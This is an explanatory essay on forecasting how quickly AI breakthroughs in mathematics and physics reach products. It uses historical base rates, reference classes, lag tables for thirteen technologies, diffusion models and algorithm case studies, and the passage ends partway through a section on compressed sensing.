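# Base rates for how soon AI breakthroughs reach the physical sciences, engineering and products

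## What is being forecast, and how does a base rate help?

In autumn 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AI has also produced results in physics and engineering, but most are still preprints, simulations or lists of candidates, and very little of this work is in products that customers can buy. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, reports that Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010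 Nobel Prize in physics, saw no major breakthrough in the past five or six years of AI work on new materials.

Nobody can yet observe how long AI's results in physics and circuit design will take to reach products, so forecasters usually start with the record of earlier technologies. They look at how many laboratory results became products and how many years that took. A frequency of this kind is called a base rate. To use one, a forecaster must first decide what to count and which past cases to include, and both decisions are harder than they sound.

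### Why software and mathematics came first

In software and mathematics, unlike most of engineering, a computer can check the answer. A programmer can compile and test code much faster than anyone could write it. The essay *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) puts mathematical proofs in the same group because of proof assistants, which are programs that check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean.

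Alpöge released the Riemann proof on November 20 as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code with no ordinary paper, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. They ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). They also certified the statement of the theorem, because a checker cannot tell whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". Five days after Alpöge's release, a Stanford physicist posted a quantum theory of gravity worked out with an OpenAI model. Physicists are still contesting it, and no program can check whether it describes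 nature.

Cheap checking helps people decide which answers to keep. It also helps to produce better models in the first place. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, and the score on each attempt shifts it towards whatever scored well. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* turns this into a "law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The essay lists five properties that make a task suitable:

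- everyone agrees what a good answer is;
- checking an answer takes seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check ranks answers, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

A formal proof has the first four, while a candidate material for a computer chip may have only the first. Somebody has to make a sample, measure it and find out whether the material survives manufacturing, and impurities in the sample can make the results wrong. Circuit design falls somewhere in between, since engineers can simulate a circuit at length before they pay to have it made.

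"Proportional" is figurative here, because nobody has measured either quantity. The essay's main evidence is that AI has beaten most popular benchmarks. This is true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers pick benchmarks that are easy to score and the beaten ones aren't a fair sample of tasks. The argument from speed is better, because training works best with a great many scored attempts, and furnaces and clinical trials are too slow to provide them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast for medicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

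In a small industry experiment, language models found materials that passed computational checks more easily than ones that could plausibly be made. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers want for stacking memory on top of processors. All seven found candidates that passed the checks, and the best model averaged four per run, but only one candidate across all the models had a plausible synthesis route. The company is now trying to confirm the finds in its own laboratory.

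AI models can now do difficult calculations in physics, as they can in mathematics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per correct answer, and it found errors in the human solutions (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Physicists still have to run experiments and choose which questions to work on. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) argues that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter.

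The astrophysicist Adam Frank draws the boundary elsewhere, between mathematics and the rest of science. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), he argues that mathematics resembles chess because it has formal rules, which machines handle well, while the rest of science deals with a messy world where nobody can anticipate what a new experiment will find. He seems right about experiments, but Raju's results suggest that the boundary lies within physics, with theory largely on the mathematical side.

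The boundary may not be permanent. A commenter on the forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are expensive to check from tasks that are hard to check for other reasons, and expects AI to automate the expensive ones much sooner. Most tasks in the physical sciences seem to be the expensive kind. For example, whether a material conducts heat is a clear question that a laboratory can answer, but the test costs money.

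Delivery is also easy in software and mathematics. A finished program can reach its users within minutes, and a theorem is itself what mathematicians wanted, whereas a new battery still needs a factory line. But checking is starting to hold up software too. AI now produces more code than people can review line by line, and MIT Sloan reports that the code often ships anyway. Laboratories can't skip testing in the same way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI helps less with bench work, as Hall (2026) noted of the same survey in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, so ideas are accumulating at the step that AI speeds up least.

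### Five dates that "reaching products" can mean

People who ask when an AI result will reach products may have any of five dates in mind. Electric power has passed all five.

| Date | What has happened by then | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| First result | Someone demonstrates the effect or proves the idea | 1831: Michael Faraday produces a current by moving a magnet through a coil |
| Working prototype | A device does the job in its maker's hands | 1832: Hippolyte Pixii builds a hand-cranked generator |
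| First sale or routine service | Customers pay for it or rely on it | 1882: Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station supplies lower Manhattan |
| Wide use | A large share of possible users have it | About 1925: half of American homes have electricity |
| Visible effect on productivity | Output per hour rises in national statistics | 1920s: productivity growth in American factories jumps |

Some of the gaps between these dates have names. The market lag is the time from the first laboratory or theoretical result to the first product on sale or in routine service, which was 51 years in this case. The diffusion lag, from the first product to wide use, was about another 43 years. The productivity lag, from first commercial use to a visible effect on output per hour, was about 40 years for American factories. Economists who compare countries also refer to an adoption lag, the time from a technology's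 invention to its arrival in a given country.

The dates are less exact than they look in a table. Pearl Street sold lighting to the public, but a silver-plating firm in Birmingham, England, had already begun using a generator in the mid-1840s. Counting that as the first routine service gives a market lag of about 13 years. The "half of homes" threshold is also a convention, and a threshold of a quarter would give an earlier year.

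Two forecasters in 1831 who knew all of this in advance could still disagree about how long electricity would take to reach products. One might think of the plating works and answer 13 years, while the other might think of output per hour across American industry and answer 90.

Something similar may be happening among materials scientists now. 詹 quotes Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, who says that a new material usually needs 10 to 20 years to get from laboratory discovery to engineering use. In the same article, a professor at Northwestern University says that developing an alloy once took perhaps 20 years and may now take between six months and three years. The two may disagree about how much difference AI has made. They may also be timing different things, if "developing an alloy" ends with a working recipe and "engineering use" includes qualification,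 the tests a material must pass before customers or regulators accept it.

AI's recent results in physics have mostly reached only the first of the five dates. The physicist Nathaniel Craig, who worked with GPT-6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, calls the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", according to VentureBeat. First sale or routine service is probably the most workable date to forecast. It tends to leave a public record, which many prototypes don't, and it doesn't require separating one technology's effect on national productivity from everything else that affects it.

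### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of 100 past laboratory results in some field became products, the base rate for the field is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about a new result can start from that figure. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the classic reason for using base rates, which is that people who plan a project step by step tend to underestimate how long it will take because they pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out.

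Deciding which cases are "comparable" is difficult. Any case belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise under the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency, so a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the number a personal degree of belief.

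An AI-proposed insulator for chips belongs to several classes. One is new materials, for which Zhang's 10 to 20 years is a reasonable start. Another is changes that chip makers have fitted into existing production lines, where the delays may be shorter. A third is computer-predicted materials, most of which nobody has ever made. According to 詹, Google DeepMind's GNoME model predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and classified 380,000 of them as stable, while people had previously confirmed fewer than 50,000 stable inorganic materials. The share of results that end in products will be tiny if every prediction counts as a result, and far larger if only materials that somebody has made and measured count, so the base rate for the same insulator depends on that definition.

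The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here is "materials that AI discovered", but it has hardly any finished cases, so its statistics aren't reliable. It is also only a few years old, so any member that has already reached the market must have done so within a few years, and an average over those members would make the whole class look fast. Forecasters therefore have to use wider and older classes, whose members were developed without AI.

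The forum post *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* notes that people can end up arguing about which reference class to use. With AI, for example, someone who classes an AI-designed material as software expects it within months, while someone who classes it as a material expects it in the 2040s. These forecasts differ because of the class chosen, not because of an arithmetic mistake. Forecasters can address this by running the forecast with several classes and seeing how much the answer changes.

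### Turning a base rate into a probability

The calculation needs two quantities, both taken from the reference class. Let p be the share of results that ever become products. Let F(t) be the share of those eventual products that arrive within t years of the first result. The chance that a new result has become a product by year t is then

pF(t).

F rises from 0 towards 1 as the years pass, so the chance rises towards p but never exceeds it. F and p are worth keeping apart because they come from different records. Histories of famous inventions are a fair source for F, but they leave out the failures, so they can't supply p. F must also refer to the same one of the five dates throughout, because the curve for first sale rises much earlier than the curve for wide use.

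Many forecasts start partway through, with a result that is already a years old and no product in sight. At the outset, the chance of a product between year a and year t was p(F(t) − F(a)). The chance of reaching year a without one was 1 − pF(a). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the chance of a product between a and t, given that none has appeared by a:

p(F(t) − F(a)) / (1 − pF(a)).

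Suppose 30% of results in a class ever become products (p = 0.3), and of those, 10% do so within five years (F(5) = 0.1) and 30% within ten (F(10) = 0.3). For a five-year-old result with no product, the top of the fraction is 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.06 and the bottom is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97, so the chance of a product in the next five years is about 6%.

The answer is nearly proportional to p. Halving p to 0.15 lowers the answer to about 3%, so a poor estimate of the failure rate causes as much error as a poor estimate of the delays.

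The same formula shows how much a lack of products so far should change a forecast. In the slow class above, five years without a product lower the chance that one will ever appear only from 30% to about 28%. In a fast class with the same p, where 80% of eventual products arrive within five years, the same five years without a product lower it from 30% to about 8%. Whether the shortage of AI-discovered materials on the market should worry an optimist therefore depends on which class those materials belong to.

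If 20 results each had a 6% chance of becoming a product in the next five years, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 72%. The outcomes probably aren't independent. Twenty candidate materials, for example, may all be waiting for the same few laboratories or the same qualification tests, and a delay there would hold up the whole group.

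## How long do new technologies take to reach the market and spread?

To estimate F(t), the share of eventual products that arrive within t years, a forecaster needs past technologies with known dates. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) dated 13 technologies to learn how soon a new low-carbon invention could affect emissions. The median time from invention to wide use was 32 years, with a range from 20 to 69.

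### Thirteen technologies from invention to wide use

Time is measured from the year when somebody first tested a working version in a laboratory, often decades after the underlying science was discovered. The market lag ends at the first sale for consumer goods. For power stations, it ends when the first commercial unit supplies the grid, and demonstration plants don't count. Wide use begins when the number of units in use first reaches 20% of its all-time peak, or 20% of peak capacity for power stations. Gross and colleagues accept that a threshold of 15% or even 50% would have been as defensible.

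A technology can pass this mark while it still has a small share of its market, because the mark is measured against the technology's own peak. Solar power took 55 years to pass it in Germany. The UN patent agency, WIPO, reports in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* that solar also took more than half a century to reach about 1% of the electricity market.

| Technology | Country | Invention | Market lag (years) | Diffusion lag (years) | Total (years) |
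|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED light | UK | 1992 | 10 | at least 14 | at least 24 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
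| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Solar power on the grid | Germany | 1954 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 23 | 46 | 69 |

The median market lag and the median diffusion lag are both 18 years. They sum to 36, but the median total is 32, because the medians of two parts don't necessarily add up to the median of the whole. The gas turbine's diffusion lag is awkward to measure because Europe restricted burning gas for power for 15 years. Gross and colleagues count those years as part of the lag. Britain's first commercial plant opened only in 1990, after the restriction.

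The four electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years in total, compared with 27 for the nine end-use and consumer products. Most of that gap opens before the first sale. The median market lag is 24 years for electricity generation and 12 for the other products, while the median diffusion lags are 19 and 15 years. Gross and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Power stations last for decades, so utilities replace them slowly, and engineers need time to scale up new designs. Regulation can also add to the market lag. WIPO puts the average time from discovery to regulatory approval for genetically modified crops at 16.5 years.

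The car's 46-year diffusion lag surprised Gross and colleagues, but it mostly comes from their definition. The number of cars in America kept growing through the twentieth century as population and incomes rose, reaching 258 million in 2014. Their threshold is a fifth of that, or more than 50 million, which the country didn't reach until 1954, when cars were already common.

### Why replacements can spread faster

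Five of the 13 technologies replaced something people already used, such as an older kind of television or light bulb. Their median time from invention to wide use was 27 years. Four others created new markets (the car, the first televisions, the cash machine and the video recorder), and their median was 35.5 years.

The usual explanation is that a replacement can use infrastructure and services that already exist. People who bought LCD televisions already had a socket, an aerial and programmes to watch. Buyers of the first televisions needed somebody to build transmitters and make programmes, and drivers needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. When a product needs new infrastructure, few people buy it until the infrastructure exists, and few companies build the infrastructure until people buy the product. WIPO draws the same contrast between large language models, which spread over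 the existing internet, and electric cars, which need charging stations.

This explanation is plausible, but the 13 cases are only weak evidence for it. Cash machines and video recorders took 22 and 27 years, about as long as the replacements, so the difference between the groups comes from the car and the first televisions. Most of the difference also arises before the first sale. The median market lag was 21 years for the new-market products and 10 for the replacements, while the median diffusion lags were 16.5 and 15. If missing infrastructure mainly slowed the spread of products already on sale, the diffusion lags should differ more.

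*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) provides better evidence. It found that the early period of experiments and first markets lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. Other things being equal, this period was shorter for technologies that could readily substitute for existing ones. The size and initial cost of a unit didn't seem to matter.

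Energy researchers disagree about how far fast cases can be generalised. Gross and colleagues describe Benjamin Sovacool's list of quick transitions, which includes French nuclear power and better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and others replied that these were mostly substitutes for older technologies, products already proven in other markets, or products that clearly benefited users. If they are right, an AI-designed material that a chip factory can run through its existing machines should spread faster than one that needs new machines, though it would still have to pass qualification.

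The market lag may also help predict the diffusion lag. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch took longer to reach peak sales. The two lags are barely correlated across Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies (coefficient about 0.17), but 13 cases are too few to contradict that finding.

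### The logistic curve

After launch, use often follows an S-shape, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states in 1957. The standard formula is the logistic curve

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where y(t) is the amount in use in year t, K is the final level, m is the year in which use reaches half of K, and r is the speed parameter. If s = y/K is the share of final use, the formula rearranges to

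ln(s / (1 − s)) = r(t − m).

The left-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, at 10% of final use and ln(9), or about 2.2, at 90%. It grows by r each year, so the increase of about 4.4 needed to go from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r years.

The video recorder, for example, went on sale in Britain in 1975 and reached 20% of its peak in 1983. If 1% of the eventual peak was in use at the start, the left-hand side rose by 3.21 in eight years, from ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. That gives r = 3.21/8 = 0.40, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/0.40 = 11 years. The result depends a good deal on the assumed starting share. With 0.1% in use at launch, r would be 0.69 and the climb would take just over six years.

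The same calculation for the median diffusion lag of 18 years, again starting from 1%, gives r = 0.18 and a climb of about 25 years. Such a product would need another 20 years to go from 20% of final use to 90%, so Gross and colleagues' "wide use" is an early stage of the spread.

The curve describes a finished spread much better than it forecasts one. Its growth rate is r(1 − s), which is close to r while s is small. A product at 2% of its final level grows at nearly the same rate as one at 5%, so early sales can be used to estimate r but provide very little information about K. Real sales also grow less smoothly than the formula implies. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) found that sales of new household durables tend to take off abruptly, with an average jump of more than 400%. The logistic formula leaves out the date of that jump, which may matter more than anything else about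 the curve to a company deciding when to build a factory.

### Why a cross-country lag is not the time to a first product

The best-known averages in this field are for adoption lags, which end when a technology reaches a given country, not when it is first sold anywhere. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated a mean lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found a mean of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The newest estimate, by three WIPO economists, is a mean of 41 years across 139 countries. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), raised the number of technologies to 31 by adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network.

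For most countries and technologies, nobody recorded the year of arrival. The economists infer it from the way a country's use of the technology grows. In simplified form, their model is

log of use = a + bt + c ln(t − T),

where T is the year of arrival, a is a constant for the country, and b and c describe the technology. The model also adjusts for national income. The slope of this curve is b + c/(t − T), which is steep just after arrival and then flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived there recently.

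Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a working version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, illustrate the method with the tonnage of steam and motor ships. They date the technology's arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measure each lag from an American steamboat patent of 1788, which gives Nigeria a lag of 171 years. The 1959 date marks the arrival of a Nigerian merchant fleet, since steamships had been calling at Nigerian ports for about a century by then.

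A mean over many countries consists mostly of delays like Nigeria's, in which a product long on sale elsewhere reaches one more country. In the working version, the telephone has a mean lag of 54 years, but the American lag is only about two. The starting dates widen the difference between an adoption lag and a market lag, because for some technologies the count begins at commercial launch and so includes no market lag. Comin and Hobijn count electricity from the opening of Pearl Street in 1882, which leaves out the half-century after Faraday's experiment. Fink and colleagues count each generation of mobile network from its commercial launch.

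The adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it takes to spread there, and a technology that has arrived may be used very little. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them.

The method also fails often. In their working version, Comin and Hobijn discard about a third of their estimates, mostly because those estimates imply that a country had the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Fink and colleagues discard 43% of theirs.

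### How much of the acceleration survives?

All of these studies find that newer technologies arrive sooner. Comin and Hobijn report in their working version that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented, and that this rate was about the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

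The 15-year figure doesn't match their own estimates. Only two of their technologies date from after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, with mean lags of 7 and 2 years. The mean for all their technologies since 1950, weighted by the number of countries, is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may describe that larger group.

The post-1950 group mixes different kinds of technology. Its six digital technologies, from personal computers to 4G, have a mean lag of about 10 years. Organ transplants, heart surgery and a new steelmaking furnace average about 15 years. Solar power, wind power and electric cars average about 39 years, the same as the mean for the ordinary car, which dates from 1885. Much of the fall in the overall average therefore comes from a change in what people were inventing.

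Fink and colleagues also find that, for technologies invented after 1990, lags shrank by 5.7% with each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% for earlier technologies. The faster rate is based entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, successive versions of one technology, which operators introduced to customers who mostly had phones already. WIPO's most striking example is ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The type of neural network behind it dates from 2017, so the lag would be five years if measured from then.

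**Unfinished cases.** Any list of recent successes leaves out inventions that are still spreading, which can make diffusion appear to speed up. Statisticians call this truncation. Suppose that in every decade half of all inventions take 20 years to reach wide use and the other half take 60. In 2020, the finished cases from 1950 will show an average lag of 40 years, but those from 1990 will show an average of 20, because the slow half has not yet reached wide use. The lag appears to have halved although the pace of diffusion has not changed.

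Fink and colleagues' estimates for mobile networks could have this problem. Their data end in 2023, so they can't include a lag longer than 14 years for 4G, which launched in 2009. They kept 32 of the 54 countries with usable data on 4G, and 23 of the 110 with usable data on 2G.

Gross and colleagues' list includes one technology, LED lights, that clearly hadn't finished spreading. LEDs made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, but the median counts their 24 years so far as the full time they took to reach wide use. Treating the 24 years as a minimum puts the overall median between 32 and 39 years. The list also leaves out other slow technologies. According to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation*, the International Energy Agency expects some, such as heavy electric trucks and carbon capture, to take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a prototype to 1% of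 the market, even with an immediate worldwide push towards net-zero emissions.

Gross and colleagues chose technologies that succeeded, and the cross-country studies cover major technologies that spread to many countries, so their lags are evidence about F, not p. Treating 32 years as the typical wait for any new invention would assume that every invention succeeds.

**Disputed dates.** Gross and colleagues date wind power from 1957, and Fink and colleagues date it from 1978, when a large turbine began running at Tvind in Denmark. With the 1957 date, Fink and colleagues' mean lag for wind would be 44 years instead of 23. The market lag for solar power varies even more. It could be one year, 37 years or more than a century, depending on which events mark its start and end. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect in the 1870s. Bell Laboratories made its silicon cell in 1954, and a year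 later Bell used a panel of these cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. The first commercial supply to the German grid came in 1991.

The 20% mark depends on a product's peak, which may not have happened yet. If the eventual peak is twice the current level, the true date of wide use is the year the product reached 40% of the current level, which is later than the recorded date. This makes products that are still growing seem to spread faster than those that have already peaked.

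Some acceleration remains after accounting for these objections. Fink and colleagues' steelmaking estimates cover roughly comparable technologies. The mean lag was 66 years for steel production (dated from 1855), 48 for the electric arc furnace (1907) and 14 for the oxygen furnace (1950). Even the oxygen furnace has had more than half a century to spread, so truncation can't explain much of the fall. But the oxygen furnace was also a replacement in an industry that many countries already had.

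Data on American household goods are stronger evidence because they follow similar products in a single country. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) fitted logistic curves to the spread of 31 electrical durables between 1923 and 1996. According to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of WIPO's 2026 report, the time from limited use to near saturation had roughly halved by the 1980s. The study attributes the change partly to rising incomes, low unemployment and changes in households, which have little bearing on how fast a chip maker adopts a new material.

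Newer technologies reached wide use faster in Gross and colleagues' data, but much of the difference disappears when similar products are compared. The five technologies from 1941 to 1957 took a median of 40 years to reach wide use, and the six from 1964 onwards took about 26. But four of the older five generate electricity, and none of the newer six does. The only consumer product in the older group, the video recorder, took 27 years, which is typical of the newer group.

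The market lag, which matters most for predicting first products, does seem to have shortened for consumer goods. It was 19 to 26 years for the car, the first televisions and the video recorder, and 5 to 13 years for the six later products. The choice of dates may again account for part of the change. Gross and colleagues count the LED light's lag from 1992, but an engineer at General Electric had made a visible-light LED in 1962. Counted from 1962, the lag was 40 years, the longest in the table.

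## How long do results in mathematics and algorithms take to reach products?

The 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues dated are all physical devices, and each was timed from the first test of a working version. A theorem or an algorithm usually starts as a paper, and nobody records which papers ended up in which products. Economists have instead traced citations from patents back to papers, asked companies where their products came from, and looked for the effect of research on industrial output.

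### Citations from patents to papers

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. They counted the citations separating each paper from the nearest patent. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, 2 if no patent cites it but a distance-1 paper does, and so on.

When a patent cited a paper directly, inventors applied for the patent 6.66 years after the paper on average. Indirect links, which run through a chain of citations, took longer but typically appeared within 20 years, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017). Mathematics was the field patents were least likely to cite directly, though it had many indirect links. Computer science was among the most likely. A theorem in number theory, for example,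 might reach a patent only after a computer scientist has turned it into an algorithm and an engineer has worked out how to run it on a chip. The 6.66-year average therefore suits applied computing better than pure mathematics, for which 20 years is probably a better starting point.

Among papers with at least one citation, 80% could be traced forward through citations to a patent. That figure isn't an estimate of p, the share of results that ever become products, because it leaves out uncited papers and many patents never lead to a product. A chain of four citations also doesn't show that the inventor needed the original paper.

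The delays also depend on the years covered. In this dataset, the delay can be at most five years for a paper from 2010 and must be at least 26 years for one from 1950. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), which traces patent citations to research on human-computer interaction, gives a much longer average delay for science as a whole, 14.4 years. That average rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. The rise seems to contradict the evidence that technologies now spread faster, but part of it may have occurred because inventors in 2018 had more decades of searchable papers to cite.

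Patent citations are also a poor record of what inventors used. American law requires applicants to disclose documents that bear on whether their invention deserves a patent, and these make up most of the list on the patent's front page. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019) point out in *In-Text Patent Citations* that applicants don't have to list the tools that helped them build the invention or the facts that led them to it. A mathematical method is often a tool of this kind. Inventors do mention such tools and facts in the body of the patent, where they explain how the invention works, but only 31% of the academic citations there also appear on the front page, and only 24% of the front-page citations appear in the body.

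Mathematics is also harder to trace through patents because American courts don't allow patents on a bare formula. Programmers can put a new algorithm into free software without patenting anything, so these data miss some of the fastest routes from paper to product.

### Evidence from companies and industries

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms about products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives said about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. The mean time from the research to the first commercial introduction was about seven years.

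Mansfield's seven-year average is close to a market lag, but two of his definitions shorten it. He counted research as "recent" only if it came from the 15 years before the product, so no lag could be longer than that. He also measured the lag from the last finding a product needed, so a 1984 product that relied on a theorem from 1970 and a measurement from 1979 would have a lag of five years. The mathematical finding is often the older one, so the average probably understates the lag for mathematics.

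An earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no 15-year limit and found nearly the same average, 7.2 years. This is some evidence that the limit did not distort the average much, although the earlier study covered inventions conceived at universities, which may have started closer to a product.

The lag was also about 0.4 years longer for each extra billion dollars of a firm's annual sales. Metals firms took almost six years longer than other firms of the same size, though the sample included only six metals firms. Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 and found a shorter lag, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

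Company scientists seem to learn of new research, and may build on it, years before their company sells anything that uses it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) found that papers by company scientists most often cite university papers about three years old. The mean age is roughly twice that, because a few citations are to much older papers.

Research takes longer still to affect output. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) reports that James Adams, the first of those three economists, estimated in 1990 that academic research takes about 20 years to affect an industry's productivity, or about 10 years for computer science and engineering. These figures include the market lag and at least part of the productivity lag, so they don't conflict with Mansfield's seven years. *The Returns to Science in the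 Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also assumes 20 years between science and technology at the frontier, but warns that Adams's data are old and that economists have since improved on the statistical methods.

### Five algorithms from publication to product

Individual cases show what the averages hide. The five algorithms below all succeeded, so they provide no evidence about p.

| Algorithm | Published | First product or routine service | Market lag (years) | What took the time |
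|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 1998 | 1998: Google's search engine | Under 1 | Very little |
| Karmarkar's method | 1984 | 1988: AT&T's KORBX system | 4 | Writing fast, reliable software |
| Polar codes | 2009 | 2019: 5G phone networks | 10 | Better decoders and a new standard |
| Compressed sensing | 2006 | 2017: MRI scanners | 11 | Clinical testing, faster processing and approval |
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1962 | Mid-2000s: satellite television | About 40 | Waiting for cheap, powerful chips |

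The median of the five cases is 10 years. *What Next?*, a 1999 account of research goals for computing, also gives 10 years as the typical time for a research idea to reach products, and says relational databases were researched for nearly a decade before they became products. Five cases are too few to establish a reliable median, but they suggest why some algorithms take longer than others.

**PageRank** ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. Its inventors, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had a working search engine at Stanford when they published the method, and they founded Google the same year. They needed only ordinary computers and a copy of the web, and they could put the service online without anyone's permission.

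Narendra Karmarkar's method solves linear programs, problems of finding the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest flight schedule for an airline with a fixed number of aircraft. His employer, AT&T, patented the method and in 1988 began selling it as KORBX, a package of software and a parallel computer that cost up to $8.9 million. Few customers bought it. The method spread because other researchers wrote their own versions for standard machines, and by the early 1990s commercial optimisation packages included these versions.

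**Low-density parity-check codes** correct errors in transmitted data. The sender adds extra bits, each of which checks a small group of the others, and the receiver repeatedly revises its guess about every bit until all the checks agree. Robert Gallager worked this out at MIT around 1960, when the necessary computing was far too expensive, and most engineers forgot about it. In 1993 a French team published turbo codes, which decode in a similar step-by-step way and perform about as well. 3G phone networks were using turbo codes by 2001. Their success led researchers to rediscover Gallager's codes in the mid-1990s, and satellite television adopted those about a decade later. Turbo codes therefore took about 8 years to reach the market and Gallager's codes about 40, mainly because suitable chips were available in the 1990s but not in 1960.

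**Polar codes** do the same job, and their delay came partly from the time it took to turn a theorem into a usable method. Erdal Arıkan proved that they approach the greatest possible rate of reliable transmission as blocks of data become longer. But phones send short blocks, on which polar codes with Arıkan's original decoder did worse than existing codes. In 2011 Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy published a decoder that largely fixed the problem by keeping a list of likely messages instead of just one. Phones and networks must use the same code, so polar codes also had to be included in a standard. In 2016 the standards body for mobile networks chose them for 5G's control signals and Gallager's codes for the data itself. Operators began selling 5G phone service in 2019.

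**Compressed sensing** lets an MRI scanner build an image from fewer measurements, which shortens the scan. It relies on the fact that most medical images are compressible: in a suitable mathematical form, nearly all of their entries are close to zero. The computer looks for the image x that solves

minimise ‖Wx‖₁ subject to ‖Fx − y‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here y is the set of measurements, F calculates what the scanner would measure for an image x, and W converts the image into its compressible form. The first expression adds up the sizes of that form's entries, which favours images with few large ones. The second keeps the image consistent with the measurements to within the noise level ε. If only k of n entries matter, roughly k log(n/k) random measurements are enough, whereas older theory required about n.

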